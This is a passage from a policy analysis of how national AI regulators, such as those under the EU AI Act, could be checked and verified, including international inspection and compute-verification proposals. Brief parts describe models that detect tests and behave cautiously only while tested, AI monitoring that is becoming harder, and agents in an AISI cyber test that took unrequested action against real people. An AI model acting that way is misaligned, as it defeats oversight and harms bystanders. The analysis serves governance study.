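The delays also changed the law. The amending regulation lists the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, along with the late arrival of technical standards. There was a practical case for postponement, because companies cannot get a certificate from an assessor that nobody has approved. But it also meant that governments that missed their deadline helped delay the rules their regulators were supposed to enforce, so a government that disliked those rules would have had little reason to hurry.

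The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 1 September it sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). By October it faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

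### How the Commission can check national authorities

The European Commission learns about national authorities mainly from their own governments. Article 70 requires each state to give its authorities adequate money, equipment and staff, and to report every two years on whether it has done so. The Commission wrote to governments asking for the first of these reports and for national rules on penalties. No consolidated staffing figures appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the designated authorities are ready to work.

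Market surveillance authorities must also report each year on the banned practices they found and what they did about them, and governments must report the fines. These reports can show that a regulator has been inactive, but not why.

The Commission passes the staffing reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state and may make recommendations. Marcelin notes that the Board can only advise and co-ordinate. Its members represent the governments whose budgets they discuss, so they may be reluctant to criticise one another.

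The Commission has more power over individual national decisions. Suppose the French authority takes a recruitment tool off the French market after finding that it discriminates against women. If the problem extends beyond France, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure stands and the other states must take similar steps. If someone does, the Commission decides whether France was right, normally within six months, and all states must follow its decision.

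This procedure, in Articles 79 and 81, can correct a regulator's wrong decision, but it starts only when a regulator acts. The AI Act partly makes up for this by letting each authority police its own market, wherever the supplier is based. If the supplier's home regulator ignores the recruitment tool, the French regulator can still ban it in France. For systems under the AI Office's sole control, a national authority that suspects a violation can send the office a reasoned request, and the office has four months to say whether it will act.

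If a government fails in its duties, the Commission can open infringement proceedings. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which normally gives the government two months to reply, and then a reasoned opinion that sets out the breach. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

The Commission has warned that it may use this procedure against states without AI authorities, but it does not appear to have announced any such case. It has done so under other EU laws, at very different speeds:

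- In April 2024 it sent letters to six states that had not designated or fully empowered a co-ordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe. The deadline had passed only two months earlier. A year later it decided to take five states to court over the same duty.
- In 2024 it also sent letters to 18 states that had not appointed an authority under the Data Governance Act, which covers data sharing (Agence Europe lists them).
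- In November 2026 it sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate or notify all their authorities under a law against deforestation, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). That deadline had passed almost three years earlier.

Infringement proceedings work better against a member state that has not set up an authority than against one whose authority is weak. To show that an authority has too few engineers or avoids difficult cases, the Commission would need evidence from inside it, and the AI Act does not provide for regular inspections of national regulators.

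### Complaints about Ireland's data protection regulator

EU data protection law offers a longer record of what happens when other countries think a national regulator is too lenient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission took on lead responsibility for overseeing how these companies handle people's data throughout the EU.

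Other regulators have a say before a case closes. The lead regulator sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national regulators, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the lead regulator. In several large cases, the Board's intervention led to much higher fines than Ireland had proposed:

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
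|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's legal basis for personalised advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

The advertising case began with a complaint from noyb, an Austrian privacy group, on the day the GDPR took effect, and it lasted more than four and a half years. Ireland's draft decision had also accepted Meta's main legal argument, which the Board rejected.

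Critics saw a government protecting companies that brought it jobs and tax revenue. The Irish regulator answered that the cases were large and legally new, and that it had to give companies a fair hearing. By the law firm DLA Piper's count, Ireland had imposed about €3.5 billion of Europe's €5.9 billion in GDPR fines by January 2025. That total is weak evidence of strictness, because Ireland supervised the richest companies and much of the sum came from cases in which other regulators had overruled it. Its draft decisions are better evidence, since they record what it would have done alone, but a lenient draft could reflect either reluctance to enforce or an honest disagreement about the law.

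In May 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Ireland, but the Commission declined. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, then complained that the Commission was not monitoring Ireland properly. It took the complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. After the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission agreed in January 2023 to ask every national regulator for an update on its large cross-border cases every two months. These confidential updates list the main steps in each investigation with their dates, so the Commission can see when a case has stalled.

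The EU also adopted new procedural rules in 2025, which will normally give the lead regulator 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. They apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the first complaints. Deadlines address slowness but not leniency, so the Board's power to overrule the lead regulator remains the main check on the substance of its decisions. The Irish regulator challenged the limits of that power in court after the Board told it to open a further investigation of Meta, but the EU's General Court ruled against the regulator in January 2025.

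Unlike most outside bodies, the regulators that criticized Ireland saw the draft decisions, had their own citizens to protect and knew the subject well enough to argue. The AI Act has no lead regulator for most AI systems. This avoids dependence on a single country, but it also means that an authority that decides to do nothing doesn't have to show the others a draft. The 2026 amendments reduce the risk of a similar dispute over the largest AI developers by putting the AI Office in charge of the systems these developers build on their own models. But if the AI Office is too slow or too lenient, national regulators can only ask it to act and cannot outvote it.

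### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI relies much more on national oversight. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for human rights violations caused by AI, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

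These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records that the EU declared it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures when it signed. Two parties could therefore hold similar companies to different standards without breaking the convention.

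The convention also has broad exemptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development is mostly exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

Article 26 requires each party to have at least one effective, independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot demand documents from companies or fine a government.

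| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| National bodies | Authorities with specified powers, due by a fixed date | Independent oversight bodies of the state's choice |
| Reports | Resources every two years; enforcement every year | Within two years of joining, then periodically |
| Direct access to companies | AI Office, for models and some systems | None |
| If a national body is missing | Infringement proceedings and possible fines | Discussion and recommendations |
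| If states disagree | Court of Justice | Negotiation or other peaceful means |

The weaker terms have attracted countries that would not accept the EU's courts, including Canada and Japan, which signed in February 2025, and Uruguay, which signed that September. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the Dutch register showed no other ratification by the end of June. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, and the EU counts only towards the total of five. As of June, no state had to report to the conference, so nobody could judge how frank the reports would be.

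### National oversight in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

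Outsiders can read the order and notice when a model is withdrawn or released late. They are much less likely to learn which tests the government ran, what result would have stopped a release, or whether it treated companies alike. In November, The Information reported that officials were withholding information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

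Some secrecy is justified because developers could train their models to pass a published test. But in late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart released useful technical reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, describing the kinds of task and the models' scores without giving away every question. Without at least that much information, a foreign government can see that American officials are able to delay a model but cannot tell whether they do so for safety, security or commercial reasons.

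### Filing and planned legislation in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content, runs a more formal system. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company submits its documents and test results to the provincial office, which reviews them and passes them to the national regulator.

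A technical standard from 2024 set numerical targets for these tests. Companies needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group of risks concerned content that violates "core socialist values". In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. An outside body could repeat such a test on the public service, but it would need the same questions and the same criteria for an acceptable answer to get comparable results.

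The regulator publishes lists naming each service that has completed the process and its provider. By the end of March 2025, the lists included 346 services. Anyone can use them to check whether a popular chatbot has filed, which is more than the American framework offers. But the lists do not include test results, the conditions officials imposed or rejected applications. They also cover only services offered to the public in China, so they reveal little about models that companies use internally.

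China has not yet passed a general AI law. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could extend oversight to training and internal use, which the filing lists do not cover. How much foreigners could learn from this oversight would depend on whether the law also required regulators to publish their findings.

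## 2023 to 2026: could an international body check national AI regulators?

Outside the EU, no international body can inspect a national AI regulator or overrule its decisions. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to change this. Some proposals would have an international body judge governments, others would adapt the IAEA's methods, and others would measure what happens inside data centres.

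### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. To be certified, a country would have to write agreed standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Auditors would probably also check whether its regulatory system achieved a set of practical outcomes, as the Financial Action Task Force does in its effectiveness ratings.

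In one version of these standards, regulators would license AI models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Most of these rules concern development, but regulators would also control access to deployed models, and data centre operators would report customers who used frontier models for high-risk purposes.

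Certified countries would enforce the system by refusing to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them chips. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits each government's oversight of aviation and publishes the results. If American officials conclude that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, they can ban its airlines from the United States without a vote in the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to impose the trade restrictions on AI to be certified themselves, so that governments could avoid imposing them only by acting together.

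Under the proposal, governments that lack the staff to regulate could also ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to punish violations. ICAO gives similar help. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained officials there. Outside monitoring might also make a country's claims more believable. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix compared IAEA inspections to a lift company's inspections, because people would have less trust in a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift.

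Trade restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to airlines, because officials can turn away an aircraft but may be unable to tell which AI system was used to help design a product. The threat also works only if the largest markets take part and are willing to exclude one another. A small country would have good reason to fear losing its certificate, but other governments might hesitate to cut off the United States or China. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version could fail if a few key markets left. They also say little about how auditors would find out whether a regulator enforces its rules.

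### Adapting the IAEA's tools

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argued that IAEA-style verification would fail because AI is intangible, has many uses and is increasingly open to everyone. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, responds that critics usually reject the analogy at the level of the whole organisation. Krawec instead examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each. The ratings consider how difficult a tool would be technically, whether it needs co-operation between countries, who would support it and how soon it could work. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

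| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because it needs nobody's consent |
| Voluntary reports by states | Company reports on misuse, safety tests and outside audits | Medium, because companies must agree |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs a central body with power to demand it |

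The most feasible of these tools collects only published information, so it is the least able to reveal secrets. Reports of misuse are the most relevant to use obligations, but companies can leave out their worst cases. The hardware list is the most similar to nuclear accounting, but even a complete list of chips does not show which requests a model refuses.

In Krawec's hardware example, developers or data centre operators report directly to the international body, whereas the IAEA receives its lists through national authorities, which are supposed to check them first. Direct reporting would prevent a government from altering the list, but the international body would have to deal with every operator itself. Krawec also recommends comparing published information, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, as the IAEA does. A company or regulator trying to deceive the body would then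 have to keep several sources consistent, including some it did not control.

### Measuring what data centres do

Most of the technical proposals concern AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres, and how a state might evade each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. They suggest that, ideally, states might allow a dangerous project only after approving a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But they consider the science of AI safety too undeveloped for this, so they use limits on training compute instead.

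According to MIRI's *Summary* of that work, inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost immediately. To check that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run, data centres could log their work and inspectors could repeat part of it on hardware both sides trusted. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the inspected side and the inspector each repeat the work on their own computers and compare the results.

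Harack and colleagues describe how a state could prove what its data centre had done without revealing company secrets:

1. Both sides examine the data centre's hardware and control what enters and leaves.
2. As the computers work, they produce cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints that hide the data but no longer match if anyone alters it.
3. The state later sends its encrypted records to a second data centre on neutral territory.
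4. Computers there confirm that the records match the fingerprints and run the inspector's tests on them.
5. Both sides see the result, and the neutral centre deletes the records.

A domestic regulator could use the same system to convince companies that it could not leak their data. This is the most promising technical proposal for use obligations, because the tests could run on actual conversations. A provider could prove, for example, that its safety filter had checked every conversation in a given month, without letting anyone read them.

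However, the method only works for tests that software can carry out. Software could confirm that a filter was running, but somebody would still have to decide which answers count as help with a weapon. Harack and colleagues also say that their method is not enough by itself for models that use outside tools such as the internet. That is a serious limitation now that many AI systems work as agents.

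MIRI notes that some of its methods would be excessive for domestic regulators, because companies are generally less willing than hostile states to break the law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that domestic regulators and treaty inspectors have substantially different needs. *Beyond Training* (2026), which deals with controls on AI systems in use, would leave output filters, request limits, licences and off-switches to national law. An international agreement would harmonise these controls and co-ordinate verification, for example through signed records of which model ran and which tools it used. This resembles the division between a national authority and the IAEA, except that the most important records would come from hardware.

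### Doubts about an "IAEA for AI"

Accurate verification would not settle what happens when a government breaks the rules. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA and the OPCW depend largely on powerful states for enforcement. UN sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept a deal with extensive inspections, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed.

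Wasil does not reject international agreements on these grounds, because inspectors provide information that governments need and an agreement might last long enough for researchers to make advanced AI safer. But Wasil expects compliance to vary as governments and their interests change.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, Brundage accepts that such a body would not be enough but thinks it may become necessary. Most governments do not want AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easier to build, so they might agree on minimum standards. Brundage also thinks the supply of computing hardware would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because so few companies are involved. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

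But Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem, which is more relevant to use obligations. Inspectors might know about all the largest data centres and still fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. They might also have little warning, because somebody could make a dangerous change to an AI system in minutes, whereas the nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb.

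*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, and bilateral treaties 5%. The paper recommends a new inspectorate for AI that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments rarely request a challenge inspection of a state with a powerful protector.

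Automatic inspections would remove the need for a government willing to make an accusation, but they would not solve the problem Wasil raises of enforcing the result. They would also miss many violations of use obligations, because a provider that removes a filter may use no more electricity than before.

*Who watches the watchers*, an essay based on 128 arms control agreements, warns that such a body could also concentrate power. In these agreements, rights to inspect and the burden of compliance grew together, while rights to challenge a finding lagged. Countries without large AI companies might have to file reports and accept reviews while a few powerful states decided what counted as compliance. A right of appeal would be especially important in reviews of regulators, because assessing a regulator takes more judgement than weighing a container.

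### Checking the law and the regulator

The methods in earlier agreements can be tested on one obligation governing the use of AI: providers must keep their deployed models from helping people make biological weapons. An international body would first need the text of each country's law, including how it defines "help", which systems it covers, what penalties it sets and what powers it gives the regulator.

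These laws are hard to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions had defined general-purpose AI. Fifteen of them used a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea based their definition on a property of the model and added a numerical threshold. A quarter of the legal instruments covered a single sector, such as finance or the courts. A duty to stop models from helping with biological weapons might therefore be in a law on online safety in one country and a law on AI in another. A country could also get an X in a table like the 1540 matrix because its penal code bans biological weapons, even if no provider had to test its models.

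A dishonest government could easily defeat this survey by passing a model law and not enforcing it. It could also exempt a favoured company through an unpublished order.

A review of the regulator would show whether anyone could enforce the law. Reviewers would need its budget, staff records, list of supervised systems, test results and past decisions. They would learn most by choosing closed cases at random and asking the staff to repeat their work. If the staff could not explain why they had approved a model, they probably had not understood the company's evidence.

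Both the regulator and its reviewers would have difficulty finding qualified people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so even good inspectors would need frequent retraining.

A government could borrow experts for the visit or remove embarrassing files beforehand. Reviewers could counter this by checking employment records and choosing cases from a list obtained elsewhere. An instruction to leave one company alone would be much harder to detect. A regulator can be highly competent and still avoid a case that its minister does not want it to open. The review of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima showed how easily reviewers can miss this.

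### Matching records and inspecting together

The IAEA and the OPCW compare what exporters and importers report about the same shipment. Nothing equivalent exists for a conversation in which a model helps someone grow a pathogen. The user has no reason to report it, so the provider may hold the only record.

Some other records do come from two sources. If a provider sells the same model in ten countries, each country's regulator may receive the model's test results and incident reports. If the home regulator reported three serious incidents in a year but regulators elsewhere had received 20 reports about the same model, the international body could ask why. It could also compare these figures with customers' complaints, whistleblowers' accounts, cloud companies' records and a public database like the one Krawec proposes.

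Honest reports might differ, as they do for trade in chemicals, if one country counts every attempt to misuse a model and another counts only successful ones. A common definition would make the comparison more useful. A dishonest state could order its provider to send every regulator the same false report, or to run a separate domestic version that foreigners don't know about. Cryptographic commitments would prevent a company from rewriting its logs later, but not from keeping some conversations off the logged system.

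International inspectors could also join the national regulator while it tests a provider's model, as IAEA inspectors join Euratom inspectors at plants in the EU. They would need to see the questions, the model's complete answers and the regulator's reasons for passing or failing it. They should also be able to ask some of their own questions, since a regulator could choose only questions it knew the model would refuse. A joint visit would also show whether the regulator's staff understood what they were doing.

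The provider could show inspectors a different model from the one its customers use. MIRI suggests running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. Inspectors could then confirm that the tested model matched the deployed one. But MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Without secure hardware, inspectors could send the same questions to the public service before and after their visit and compare the answers. The provider could still loosen its filters the following week, so inspectors would have to repeat the comparison at unpredictable times.

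### Re-testing the regulator's findings

Inspectors could also re-test a sample of the systems that the regulator has already approved. Suppose a regulator has cleared 60 systems, six of which break the rule. The sampling formula from nuclear inspections gives the number that the international body would have to re-test to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the six.

If a re-test always exposes a violation, it needs about 20. But a test may ask the wrong questions or fail to get around a weak safeguard. If p is the chance that a re-test exposes a violation, and inspectors test n of the 60 systems, the chance of missing all six is approximately:

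(1 − pn/60)^6

| Chance that a re-test exposes a violation | Systems to re-test | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 20 | 90% |
| 50% | About 39 | 90% |
| 30% | All 60 | 88% |

The weakest test falls short of the 90% target even if every system is checked. Repeating the test could help. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, seven attempts on the same system would expose it about 92% of the time. But repetition achieves little if the model detects the test every time or the questions all miss the same weakness, just as nuclear inspectors can't correct for a scale that always reads too high by weighing the material again.

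The calculation also assumes that the six systems pass or fail independently. Many companies build their products on the same underlying model, so a weakness in the test could make it miss all six violations. In the worst case, the chance of finding any violation by re-testing all 60 systems would fall from 88% to 30%.

The test could also produce false alarms. If it wrongly fails 2% of the systems that follow the rule, checking all 54 would produce about one false alarm on average, with a 66% chance of at least one. The body would need a way to settle disputes over failed tests, or a government could dismiss every unwelcome result as an error.

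A dishonest regulator could more easily leave systems off its list. If it omitted four of the six violating systems, the list would contain 56 systems and only two violations. Inspectors with a perfect test would need to check about 39 systems instead of 20, and could never find the four omitted ones. If the regulator omitted all six, they would find nothing. The international body would therefore need its own list, drawn from app stores, customers' records, cloud companies and published information.

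Inspectors could test publicly available AI services from abroad by opening ordinary accounts, without asking anyone's permission. Nuclear inspectors lack this advantage because they cannot weigh plutonium remotely. But a provider could recognise the inspectors' accounts, block foreign users or give them a safer version of the service. Inspectors would also have no such access to systems that a company or government uses only internally.

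A confirmed violation would not show whether the regulator was dishonest, because a competent office could make six mistakes in 60 difficult cases. Inspectors would have more reason to suspect dishonesty if all six systems belonged to a company with close ties to the government, or if the regulator's files showed that its staff had found the problem and approved the system anyway.

### How far to trust the tests

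A real re-test might be unlikely to expose a violation if the model detects the test, because the model could behave more cautiously, pass, and still help a real user. This could happen even if the company and the regulator were honest. Tests that more closely resemble ordinary use would help, but inspectors would have to keep changing them as models improved.

Records of how a model behaves in ordinary use could make up for weak tests, but they may also become less reliable. Companies typically monitor an AI system by having another one review its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

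Testing can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designed its tests. An international body would need similar precautions, and might have to stop re-testing for weeks when governments most wanted an independent answer.

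Reviewers also need access to more than published reports. If a company reports that its monitoring catches nearly all dangerous requests but omits several serious failures from the public version, an international reviewer who sees only that version will probably overrate the monitoring. A regulator's summary of its own work could mislead reviewers in the same way. A treaty could require regulators to show reviewers the complete evidence behind a sample of their decisions, including what they withheld from the public.

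### Secrets, military systems, open models and foreign services

Complete access would be risky, because test questions about biological weapons can be dangerous and a company's training methods may be very valuable to its competitors. Partly for this reason, Trager and colleagues would leave inspections of leading companies to their home governments. When the international body needed secret information to set standards, it could limit access to a few people, punish leaks and hold private briefings, as the IAEA does with foreign intelligence. It could also adopt a government's recommended standard without learning all the technical reasons for it.

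These measures are better suited to writing rules than to checking regulators. A reviewer who accepts a regulator's conclusion without seeing the reasons has not verified it. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would solve more of the problem, because inspectors could run secret tests on secret records. Until its hardware is available and trustworthy, a small team with access to selected cases on the regulator's premises is probably the most realistic option. Trager and colleagues also point out that inspectors can test some things without knowing how a company built its model, such as whether the model explains how to carry out a terrorist attack.

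Military systems are harder to include. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, because they expect agreement on civilian systems to come sooner. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention have similar exemptions. A dishonest government could declare a project military to avoid inspection, or let its army and the public use the same model and refuse inspection of either use.

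An agreement could limit this abuse by covering every service offered to the public, whoever built the model. Such a rule would not stop a government laboratory from using its own model to design a biological weapon. Confidential verification might eventually extend to military data centres. Harack and colleagues designed their system for sensitive uses, but they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious effort.

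When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. MIRI says no current defence can stop a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing the model's instructions. It thinks monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be possible, but only if the model's owners can keep the weights secure in a small number of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that controls must cover every place with enough capacity to break an agreement. They expect enforcement to become harder as dangerous capabilities need less computing power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so rules on use could become unenforceable sooner than rules on training.

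The best time to check an open-weight model is before its release, while one developer still controls it and one regulator can stop it. The regulator would have to test what the model could do with its safeguards removed, so the use obligation would effectively become a capability rule. If the regulator made a mistake, nobody could recall the released copies. Data centre operators could also be required to report dangerous uses of copies they host, as Trager and colleagues propose for frontier models in general, but this would not reach people who run a model on their own machines.

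When a service crosses borders, each regulator may assume that another is responsible. A company in one country might run its model in a second and sell access to customers in a third. Trager and colleagues would require every country in the supply chain to be certified. EU rules already let authorities act against most systems sold in their own market, wherever the supplier is based.

Signed records of the kind described in *Beyond Training* could let the customer's regulator check that a service was running the version of the model that the provider's home regulator had approved. If a dishonest state approved a safe version and let the company export another, the signature would not match, provided that the company could not tamper with the hardware that produced it. If the hardware could not be trusted, the customer's regulator would have to test the service itself and be prepared to block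 it.
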